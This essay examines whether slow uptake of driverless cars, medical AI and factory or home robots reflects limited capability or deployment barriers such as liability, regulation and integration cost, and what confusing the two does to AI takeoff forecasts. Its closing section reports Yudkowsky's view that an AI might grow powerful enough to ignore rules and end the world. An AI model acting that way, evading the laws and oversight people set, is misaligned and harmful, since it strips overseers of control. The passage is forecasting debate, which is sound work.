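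The right human death rate to compare with Waymo's may be much lower than the national one, which includes fast rural roads where crashes kill more people per mile. The lower the human rate, the more miles it takes to prove safety. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, gives a lower estimate than RAND of the miles required in the United States, but he estimates 1.9 billion for Sweden because fatal crashes are so rare there.

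### Injuries give an answer sooner

It takes fewer miles to prove safety for more common events. Kalra and Paddock used national rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Cars with no failures would need only 3.9 million miles to show that their injury rate is no higher than the national one, and 1.6 million for crashes. Allowing for failures, 161 million miles would normally be enough to show a 20% improvement in injuries, and Waymo has driven more than that. A much larger improvement takes far less driving to show, which is why the insurers' institute could find a clear difference in only about 50 million miles.

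The evidence on serious crashes is already strong. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes instead of 58, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because self-driving cars may crash in different ways than human drivers do. A car that avoided most small collisions but occasionally failed badly at high speed could have a good injury record and a poor death record. Waymo's data doesn't show this pattern, but the comparison excludes freeways, where it would be most likely to appear.

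Very minor crashes provide plenty of data but are a weaker measure of how well the car drives. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in roughly the first nine months of 2026 happened while the car was stopped. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be due to a 2025 rule change that ended the requirement for companies to report the most trivial bumps, as IIHS explains.

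### A software update partly reopens the question

Waymo's cars drove the 271.3 million miles on a long series of software versions. In May 2026 Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that every affected car had received an interim remedy. The remedy presumably made the cars safer, but the earlier miles were driven without it, so strictly speaking they describe a different version of the cars.

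Suppose that Waymo released new software every month and that only miles driven with the latest version counted. Each version would drive about 17 million miles, which would give only 17% confidence even if there were no deaths. Injury crashes would still be informative, because over that distance human drivers would have about 64 by Waymo's baseline, while Waymo would have about 11 at its recent rate.

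Miles driven before a software update should count only in part as evidence of safety, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged but an update can introduce a new fault. Developers can run the new software on recordings of old situations to see what changed, but somebody still has to judge how far the earlier record applies. Kalra and Paddock add that the human death rate also changes, having fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of safer vehicles.

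### The argument against waiting for near-perfection

If proof requires deployment, regulators have to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The pair modeled future road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions. The earlier start saved more lives in the long term under every set, and in the short term under nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

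RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the result with two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until they are almost perfect, and sales begin in 2040. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The early cars save more because they start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner and get safer with driving experience.

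Much of the difference comes from the length of the delay. If a regulator asks for two more years of evidence, the wait would lead to far fewer additional deaths than the longer delay in the second future. The model also assumes that much of the improvement in the cars comes from large-scale use. If developers can achieve most of that improvement through simulation and supervised testing, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths than the model implies.

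A more basic problem is that nobody could verify the 10% improvement. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who followed the policy might allow cars that were 10% worse than human drivers. RAND acknowledges there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

Public reaction could also reverse the gains. Kalra said a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and that the best time to start is probably somewhere between the two policies. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, shows how a crash can lead to such a backlash. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. Alvarez reports that Cruise was not at fault for the first collision, but that its handling of the aftermath and of regulators contributed to its closure.

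Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that lower total harm is only the starting point. A fleet could halve deaths overall and still kill more cyclists, or repeat a mistake that its maker knew about and hadn't fixed. Many people would reject such a fleet even if they accepted that it reduced total deaths.

Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, when the report came out. RAND says he had no influence on the report.

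Kalra and Paddock suggested a middle course, in which regulators use pilot schemes to gather evidence and revise the rules on a set timetable. California's draft rules for driverless trucks resemble this. According to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*, a company would have to test with a safety driver, then without one, and complete at least 1 million miles before commercial use. A million miles without a death gives only about 1% confidence that the trucks' death rate is below the national rate. The testing could reveal a truck that crashes often, but the evidence about deaths would have to come from monitoring after deployment. IIHS thinks current federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

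### Why a safer system can be worse for the firm that supplies it

Even after a system is proven safe, it can be unclear who must pay when it fails. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year at an average cost of $500,000, and driverless cars would injure only 20. The total cost would fall from $50 million to $10 million. But thousands of drivers and their insurers share the current cost, while the carmaker, which now pays almost nothing, may have to pay the whole $10 million. It may therefore refuse to sell a system that would prevent 80 injuries a year.

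The carmaker could in principle raise its price to cover claims, because owners would save more on insurance than the carmaker would pay out. But premiums may take years to fall, and juries may award more against a large company than against an ordinary driver. One software fault can also produce many claims at once, which makes the risk harder to insure.

This barrier is weaker for companies that already pay for human mistakes. A taxi or haulage firm has to insure its drivers, so it keeps much of the saving if a machine crashes less often. Waymo runs its own service and can't easily blame a driver, but fear of liability hasn't kept it off city streets. It is also responsible for more than its software. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes, and the one most clearly attributable to Waymo happened because a wheel came off.

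### Makers that accept the blame

Some makers have taken on liability voluntarily. When Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, it said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving. Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system, which drives by itself but needs a person ready to take over. At first it worked only on suitable motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Mercedes could make this promise partly because it had excluded most of the situations in which the system might fail.

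Such a promise is useful evidence of capability, since the company loses money if it is wrong. But it shows confidence only within the stated conditions, and a company might accept some losses for publicity.

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening software IDx-DR, accepts liability for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that makers of autonomous medical AI should do both. Clinics still made little use of IDx-DR, so liability was probably not the main obstacle to its adoption.

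### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Most medical AI is assistive, so the doctor usually remains responsible. Doctors may worry that jurors will punish them for trusting a machine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this concern in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). About 2,000 American adults read a story in which an AI advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice.

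Participants judged doctors more favourably if they followed an AI's advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting that advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly protect doctors. Jurors may therefore be less hostile to AI than doctors fear.

Doctors can also risk liability by ignoring an AI. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the effect.

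A radiologist who knew this might order more tests whenever the software marked an image, even if most of the marks were wrong. Fear of lawsuits could then increase the use of AI without improving care. But these experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. The experiments also included only patients who came to harm, so they don't cover the many cases in which a doctor follows or rejects the software and nobody sues.

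### New rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance much of who is liable for how a self-driving vehicle drives. Each vehicle must have an authorised company that answers to the regulator for the vehicle's driving. A person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates an injured person first, so the victim doesn't have to find the fault in the software before being paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker.

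The Act's safety principles must also aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than matching the average driver. No country publishes a death rate for careful and competent drivers alone. If that rate were half the American average, the failure-free test would require about 550 million miles instead of 275 million. Clear liability may remove one barrier while the stricter standard makes proof harder. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

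The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers medical software and robots as well as cars. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

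A maker can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A good average safety record probably won't be a complete defence, because a product can prevent many injuries and still have a defect that causes one. Patients will find it easier to sue the maker, so hospitals may be less afraid to use the software and makers may be more afraid to sell it.

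## Robots in places where few rules stand in the way

A hotel needs no licence to use a robot to fold towels, and a mistake usually results in nothing worse than a badly folded towel. If robots spread slowly even in hotels and similar places, the likely causes are limited capability and high cost.

Robots are already widely used in factories. Factories around the world had about five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most of these repeat set movements on parts that arrive in a known position. Progress has been much slower with general-purpose robots, which are meant to handle new objects and places. Many now run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Physical Intelligence, which develops such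 models, says in its announcement *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting, rather than dexterity.

### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 the American company Figure published a test in which its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered. Figure had trained them for these chores elsewhere and did not adjust the model from one home to the next.

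Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the scoring rules Figure set in advance. A robot got no credit for finishing part of a task. It had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each, or fold each towel within three minutes so that the corners nearly met. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure.

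爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* gives success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. If failures on the three chores were independent, a household that wanted all three done would get them done only about 17% of the time (0.67 × 0.62 × 0.40).

The robots were also slow. In Figure's videos, one robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). That is over 75 seconds a towel, while most people need only a few seconds.

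Still, this kind of ability is improving quickly. Without its initial training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, the same model succeeded only 9% of the time. The new model did as well in unfamiliar homes as the previous one did at a single site where it had trained. Figure reported all these results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed.

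A rival company, 1X, takes orders for a home robot called NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. Salvador reports that NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote human expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. No law requires 1X to provide these experts. The simplest explanation for offering them is that NEO can't yet do the harder chores alone, though they may also help 1X collect training data.

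### Tests after training for a particular task

Training a robot for the exact task it will face helps, but often not enough. *LM-X* (2026), a paper that introduces a new robot model, compares it with two established ones on seven tasks, including folding cloth and inserting a battery. All three models learned from the same number of demonstrations, and each attempted every task 20 times. The paper reports average success rates of 73.5% for its own model, 50.7% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and 36.4% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. LM-X's developers had an interest in the result and may have tuned the other models less well. But a factory that adopted π0.5 would also be tuning a model it hadn't developed.

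Independent tests are scarce. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a cheap standard set-up that lets different laboratories run the same real-world tests. ACT, an older and simpler model, succeeded in 18% of attempts at the tasks it had trained on and 8% of attempts under new conditions. These results are a poor guide to the best current robots, but they are a reason to be cautious about scores from simulations. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that better fine-tuning raised one model's score on the simulated test LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1%.

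Most of these tests also measure a single attempt from a carefully prepared start. A working robot has to begin each cycle from wherever the last one left things. *Habilis-β* (2026) found that models with a high success rate on single attempts could get worse quickly when they had to repeat a task.

### One job in one factory

Robots do far better when the job is narrow and the place never changes. Xiaomi's humanoid, which feeds nuts into a car production line, went from 90.2% success in March 2026 to 98% in July, compared with about 99% for people, according to CHIP.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). On two newer jobs it had reached 90%. At one attempt every 76 seconds, the nut job has about 379 attempts in an eight-hour shift, so the robot would fail nearly eight times and a person fewer than four.

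Companies seldom publish how many hours a robot works between human interventions. The last column of the table contains estimates based on other figures, assuming that every failure requires human intervention.

| Robot and job | Success rate | Time per attempt | Time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, feeding nuts | 98% | 76 seconds | About an hour |
| Leju, loading bearing parts | Over 98% | 35 to 40 seconds | At least half an hour |
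| PIABOT, electronics trial | 100% of 2,283 tasks | About 13 seconds | More than 8 hours |
| Agibot, inspection and handling | 99.99% of over 60,000 tasks | Several robots at once | About 11 hours for the whole group |

The Leju figures come from City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, PIABOT's from Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), and Agibot's from Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع*. The companies supplied all the figures and chose the jobs. Agibot streamed its run live, which would have made failures harder to hide. PIABOT's robot completed 2,283 tasks in its shift without a failure. By the reasoning RAND used for driverless cars, this shows with 95% confidence only that the robot fails less than about once in 760 tasks.

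Reliable robots can still be slow. A skilled worker loads a part in about 15 seconds, less than half the time Leju's robots take. About a dozen of these robots handled just over 60,000 parts in a year, a job one skilled worker could have done in about 250 hours. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, another Chinese maker, admits its Walker S2 humanoid is only 30% to 50% as productive as a person. People also have to change the robot's hands between tasks. But robots can be faster at some jobs. Xinhua reports that a PIABOT robot tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker had taken about 18.

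Siemens published a less flattering account of its attempt to use π0.5 at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close flat. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth, for this one task, but concluded in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) that the success rate "did not meet expectations".

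The researchers don't give the success rate, but their breakdown of the errors allows a rough estimate. In one of the final trials, failed grasps occurred in 7.7% of the failures, or one in 13, so there must have been at least 13 failures. The trial used about 30 bags, which means the robot succeeded at most roughly 57% of the time. The most common error was to leave some of the bag's contents on top of the product. A person would shake the bag to settle the contents, but the researchers had to drop that step, partly because the model has no memory and couldn't keep track of a repeated movement.

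Robots can improve a lot with practice on the job. *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a method called RECAP, which lets a robot learn from its own attempts and from experts' corrections. The researchers tried it on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the amount of work the robot did in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

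### What it costs to fit a robot to a factory

Buying a robot often costs less than integrating it into a production line. Integration requires fixtures that hold each part in place, safety barriers, and engineers who program the robot and connect it to the rest of the line. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that this work can add up to four times the cost of the equipment itself.

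Companies still face these costs with newer robots. Siemens installed extra lights, fixtures for the box and the bin, and custom fingertips for the gripper. BMW used a Figure humanoid to move more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 hours at its South Carolina plant, but BMW also added safety barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage, as Salvador reports. Leju's robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the bearing parts steadily. Whenever a robot stops, the factory may lose output until someone restarts it.

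An invented example shows how much reliability matters to the buyer. Suppose that a robot costs $50,000 and integration another $150,000. It works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, and makes one attempt a minute, as fast as a person. It replaces one worker on each shift, which saves $100,000 a year, but maintenance costs $15,000. Each failure costs $10 in a technician's time, lost output and spoiled parts, whereas workers fix their own mistakes at no extra cost. The yearly saving is then:

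$100,000 − $15,000 − ($10 × 240,000 × failure rate)

| Success rate | Yearly cost of failures | Yearly saving | Time to recover $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | $2,400 | $82,600 | 2.4 years |
| 99% | $24,000 | $61,000 | 3.3 years |
| 98% | $48,000 | $37,000 | 5.4 years |
| 97% | $72,000 | $13,000 | 15.4 years |
| 96% | $96,000 | −$11,000 | Never |

A fall from 99% to 96% eliminates the whole saving. At 96%, the factory would lose money even if the robot and its integration were free, so by the rough test of imagining a free machine, this is a capability stall. At 98%, a free robot would only shorten the wait from 5.4 years to about 4.1.

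The result depends heavily on the cost of a failure. Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots separate pieces of fabric for sewing, reports 97% success and estimates that a robot pays for itself in about 18 months. That is plausible if a nearby worker can separate the fabric in a few seconds when the robot fails. If each failure cost $1 instead of $10, the invented factory would recover its money in 2.6 years at 97% success.

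The payback time also depends on volume. With one shift instead of two, a robot that succeeded 99% of the time would save only $23,000 a year and take almost nine years to pay for itself. A small firm that changes its products every two or three years would have to redo much of the integration long before then.

### Which visual tasks were worth automating

Cost can also block the deployment of software that doesn't need a robot. In *Beyond AI exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues examined which tasks American businesses could profitably give to computer vision, software that interprets images. They estimated how accurate a system would have to be at each task and what it would cost to build and run, then compared that cost with the wages it would save. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages that businesses paid for all the tasks studied.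 The study covered only tasks that computer vision could do in principle, so the other 77% is much closer to a deployment stall than to a capability stall.

The main reason is that most visual tasks take up a small part of anyone's day. If three shop workers, each earning $40,000 a year, spend 5% of their time checking stock for damage, a perfect system would save the shop $6,000 a year, which might not pay for its upkeep. A company that sold the same system to a thousand shops could spread the development cost across them.

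A newer study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), estimates the cost of automating more than 420 visual tasks to determine when automating part of a task is a better investment than automating all of it. It measures complexity partly by how many categories a system must tell apart. Software that helps a biologist identify animals might need to distinguish 500 species, while a check on whether a machine is running needs only two categories. The initial estimates of complexity and of how much of each task is visual are approximate because ChatGPT made them.

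General models that accept images can now do some visual tasks without custom training, which should have lowered development costs since 2024. The 23% figure is therefore probably too low for software today. The figure is much less informative about robots, because after a camera spots a bruised apple, something still has to take the apple off the belt.

### The safety standards that do apply

Factories do have some rules for robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 10218, on the safety of industrial robots and their integration, and ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks. In the United States, ANSI lists a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, which gained a part on users' responsibilities in 2026. Such standards are generally voluntary, but customers, insurers and safety inspectors may expect a company to follow them.

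None of the ISO standards properly covers a robot that has to balance. The usual way to make a factory machine safe is to cut its power, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on somebody. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing ones either exclude such robots or don't address the risks from their movement. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft still under consultation. The draft covers only the robot itself, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will follow.

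The missing standard probably discourages some buyers, and it gives cautious ones a reason to keep humanoids behind barriers, where they save less labour. But it hasn't stopped factories from using them. ISO's proposal noted that balancing robots were already used in industry, and the pilots at BMW and in China went ahead without a finished standard. The missing standard also isn't the reason a robot drops a bag or takes 40 seconds to load a part.

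### Why firms say they don't use robots

Acemoglu and colleagues analysed a government survey of more than 300,000 American firms, covering 2016 to 2018. Only 2% of firms used robots, but they employed 15.7% of workers because large firms were more likely to use them. The survey also asked firms what had held back their use of robots.

| Reason given | Firms without robots | Firms with robots |
|---|---|---|
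| Nothing held it back | 41% | 64% |
| Not applicable to the business | 50% | 8% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% |
| Technology not mature | 1% | 4% |
| Laws and regulations | 0% (rounded) | 2% |

The zero is weak evidence, because a firm that has never tried to install a robot may not know which rules would get in its way. The 2% is better evidence because those firms had dealt with the rules, and they were more than eight times as likely to name cost as rules. A Canadian survey described in Manufacturing AUTOMATION also found that funding was the main obstacle, though respondents named regulations too.

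"Not applicable" is the most common answer and the hardest to interpret. It may come from a law office that has no work for a robot, or from a workshop that makes a hundred different parts a month and has plenty of work for one, but can't find a robot that could do it at a reasonable price. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an analysis of the 2023 survey, reports that 55% of manufacturers gave this answer and only 8.3% used robots.

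Firm size helps separate the explanations. Among firms that considered robots applicable, about 19% of those with one to four employees used them, compared with about 79% of those with 25,000 or more. For specialised software, the figures were 78% and 92%. The percentages are rough because there are few very large firms, but the gap in robot use is large. Small and large firms can buy the same robots, so the robots' abilities alone don't explain the gap. A fixed cost would explain it, because a large firm can spread that cost over many more parts. Complying with rules can also be a fixed cost, but so few robot users complained about rules that the cost of integration is the more likely explanation.

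Robots also do what many firms buy them for. *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) reports that 50.8% of U.S. firms that adopted robots wanted to automate work that people did. So a small manufacturer that could use an ordinary robot arm but can't afford to install it is in a deployment stall caused by cost.

### How integration cost reflects missing ability

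Siemens paid for extra lights, a box fixed in one position and special fingertips at the Erlangen factory because the robot couldn't do the job without them. A new employee wouldn't need any of these. The same is true of the practice grasps at the bearing plant. Factories also need safety barriers partly because they can't rely on robots to avoid people. Much of what a buyer's accounts record as integration is therefore the cost of making the job easy enough for the robot.

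Some of the cost of using a robot would remain however capable it was. A factory would still have to connect it to the production software, supply it with power and train the staff who work beside it. Owners of steam-powered factories faced a similar cost when they had to rebuild around electric motors that already worked.

Home robots are the clearest capability stall in robotics. Few people would use a machine that fails at nearly half of its chores and takes over a minute to fold a towel, whatever its price. Cost better explains the limited use of ordinary robot arms in small factories, because larger factories use the same arms successfully. Humanoids in factories fall between these two cases. Some already come close to human reliability at one job, but they are often slow, and each new job takes more engineering and practice.

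If much of the integration cost comes from what robots can't yet do, better models should reduce it even if robot prices stay the same. Suppose a more adaptable robot cut integration in the invented factory from $150,000 to $30,000 and still succeeded 99% of the time. It would pay for itself in 1.3 years instead of 3.3. On a single shift, it would take about three and a half years. Tracking the engineering hours each new task takes would show whether this is happening, and would be better evidence of progress than the number of robots sold.

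## What goes wrong in takeoff reasoning when the two stalls are confused

Slow adoption of AI in medicine, driving and robotics can lead to opposite forecasts of takeoff. One forecaster sees that hospitals use little AI and concludes that AI is improving slowly. Another assumes that the machines are ready and predicts a burst of change once governments repeal the rules that hold them back. The first would be right about a capability stall and the second about a deployment stall, but each would be badly wrong about the other kind.

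### How forecasters separate ability from use

The most detailed model of takeoff is in Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. A commenter on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* later wrote that it was, regrettably, still the best in the world. Davidson asks how many years will pass between the point when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the point when it could readily take over all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that somebody could do remotely, so a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak counts, but turning the wrench does not.

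"Readily" here means that organisations could profitably do the engineering and rearrange the work so that AI can do the task, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. They need not have actually done it.

This test is stricter than asking whether a capable system exists. If a system works but a hospital would need five years to reorganise around it, the system can't readily do the task. Electric motors worked in 1900 but would have failed the test in most factories. Davidson therefore counts some of what is normally a deployment stall as missing ability. He treats regulation separately, as something that limits AI's effects on the world.

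Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing the extra "effective compute" needed to train the more capable AI by the rate at which effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much as 20% automation, or four factors of ten, though he finds anything from one to eight factors plausible. In his simplest calculation, effective compute grows by half a factor of ten each year, so takeoff lasts eight years. A fuller model, in which AI speeds up research and economic growth, gives about five years with his best guesses and a median of about three when he varies the assumptions. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* offers five arguments for later dates, but none is an objection to the feedback loop at the centre of the model.

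Davidson says the model ignores lags between developing AI and deploying it. He adjusted his forecast using his judgment, partly to allow for these lags. His median estimate for the length of takeoff stayed at three years, but his 90th-percentile estimate rose from 12.5 years to 20.

In the same calculation, if people never put AI to work and had to do all the research themselves, takeoff would last about 12 years in the best-guess case instead of five. Most of that difference comes from AI's contribution to AI research and to the economic growth that pays for it, so such a lag would matter most there. A ban on AI diagnosis would leave much of this feedback loop intact.

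In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. He expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years. But he expects society to take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, assuming the AI does what people intend. He attributes the slower pace to the usual delays in adopting technology, resistance from workers and organisations that AI would replace, and caution about giving machines control of decisions. This lag could shrink as AI improves. His *Takeoff speeds report* points out that impact would then grow faster than ability.

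Slow reorganisation can even make the takeoff in capabilities shorter. Firms usually need to restructure a job before a machine can do a fifth of it, and restructuring typically takes decades. If AI improves too quickly for firms to restructure, it can't readily do that fifth until it can do nearly the whole job. AI then reaches the 20% milestone late, close to when it reaches 100%.

Surveys of experts also have to separate ability from use. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption". The question includes cost but leaves out law and custom. In the group's 2023 survey, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

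Respondents to the same survey also forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, again under instructions to ignore adoption. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task wouldn't need another 69 years to do every occupation. Respondents may have pictured employers replacing surgeons and lawyers, despite the instructions, or the word "occupation" may have reminded them of tasks they had overlooked. Telling experts to ignore adoption therefore doesn't guarantee a consistent forecast of ability.

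### Two worlds with the same adoption curve

In two hypothetical worlds, Early and Late, the law allows only doctors to diagnose, except in small trials, and machines working alone make 1% of diagnoses every year until 2037. The legislature then repeals the law, and the share climbs to 50% by 2040. In Early, software reaches the human standard in 2027, but the law prevents its wider use for ten years. In Late, software doesn't reach that standard until 2037. A chart of adoption would be the same in both worlds.

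The table, whose figures are all invented, adds what would have happened if the legislature had repealed the law in 2030. It also shows the use of AI to find faults in factory machines. This work needs no licence but requires some of the same skills, because a mechanic must ask the operator what happened, weigh incomplete evidence and decide what to test next.

| | Early: ability arrives in 2027 | Late: ability arrives in 2037 |
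|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses by machine alone in 2033, law in force | 1% | 1% |
| Diagnoses by machine alone in 2033, law repealed in 2030 | 50% | 2% |
| Factory faults found by machine alone in 2033 | 60% | 5% |

Repeal in 2030 has a large effect in Early and almost none in Late. Forecasters usually can't arrange a repeal, but they can check whether AI is spreading in factories. It is spreading there in only one of the two worlds, while the hospital figures are still the same in both.

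The factory evidence is imperfect because software might work well on pumps but poorly on patients. Evidence from several kinds of unlicensed work would be more informative than evidence from factories alone. The law might also have contributed to the late arrival in Late, if the software needed practice on patients and the law prevented it.

The two worlds also differ in the software available by 2037. Late's program has only just caught up with doctors, while Early's has had another ten years to improve, so repeal may allow hospitals there to use a program far better than any doctor. Hospitals in both worlds could adopt the software at the same rate at first if staff and equipment limited how fast they could change, but patients in Early would receive much better care.

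### What each mistake does to a forecast

Suppose that in both worlds software matched a new medical student in 2025. A forecaster who assumes that software gains an ability only when people start using it will conclude that going from student to experienced doctor took 12 years. That is right in Late, but in Early it took two years, so there the forecaster underestimates the rate of progress by a factor of six.

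The mistake grows if the forecaster extrapolates. Suppose AI takes as long to get from the level of an experienced doctor to a level far beyond any doctor as it took to complete the previous stage. The forecaster will expect AI to reach that higher level in 2049, but in Early it did so in 2029. Someone who planned to prepare for very capable AI once hospitals began to use it would have started eight years too late. The equal stage lengths are only an assumption, but any method that starts from the date of adoption will misjudge Early.

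The opposite mistake is to see a capability overhang where there isn't one. Davidson's model can be used to estimate how large a jump in output someone might wrongly predict as a result. If AI takes over a share x of all tasks, people can move to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). For 20% of tasks, that factor is 1.25. With unlimited AI workers, the maximum is 1.25³, or about 1.95, under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks.

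A forecaster who thinks that only rules keep AI out of a fifth of all work will expect repealing them to raise output by between 25% and 95% once firms have adjusted. But if AI can't do that work, repeal will add almost nothing to output, and AI's mistakes may harm patients or road users.

A real overhang doesn't guarantee a jump in use either, because a reform may remove the wrong barrier. Clinics had permission to use IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, and could bill for it, but many still had too few patients to justify buying the camera. A forecaster needs to know which barrier is limiting use, as well as whether the system works.

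A forecaster who treats California's freeway order as mere regulation will overestimate the overhang in Waymo's cars. The same forecaster can also miss an overhang by blaming Waymo's technology for the company's absence from Washington.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on regulated work

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, debated takeoff in writing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became powerful enough to take over the world. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first single year in which it doubles. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

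Yudkowsky doubted that any such warning would appear in the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. Better translation software would not remove barriers to trade or migration, and clever building robots would not make it legal to build houses. He expected output to stay close to its trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules. He thought the technology that made true self-driving cars possible might also end the world, a few years before regulators would have approved the cars.

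Christiano replied that he did not expect rapid growth to start in housing or health care. He pointed instead to factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block these, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Ajeya Cotra, who joined the discussion, added software research and logistics, which face fewer rules and seldom deal directly with the public. In a similar reply to Dourado, an economist, *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* argues that the chip industry has plenty of room to grow even if the largest sectors stay stagnant, and that AI will increase demand for chips.

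Neither man's forecast therefore depended on hospitals adopting AI quickly, and slow adoption there is poor evidence against either. Rapid growth in chip factories and robotics would be much better evidence for Christiano's forecast. A lack of such growth would support Yudkowsky's only if the machines could do the work.

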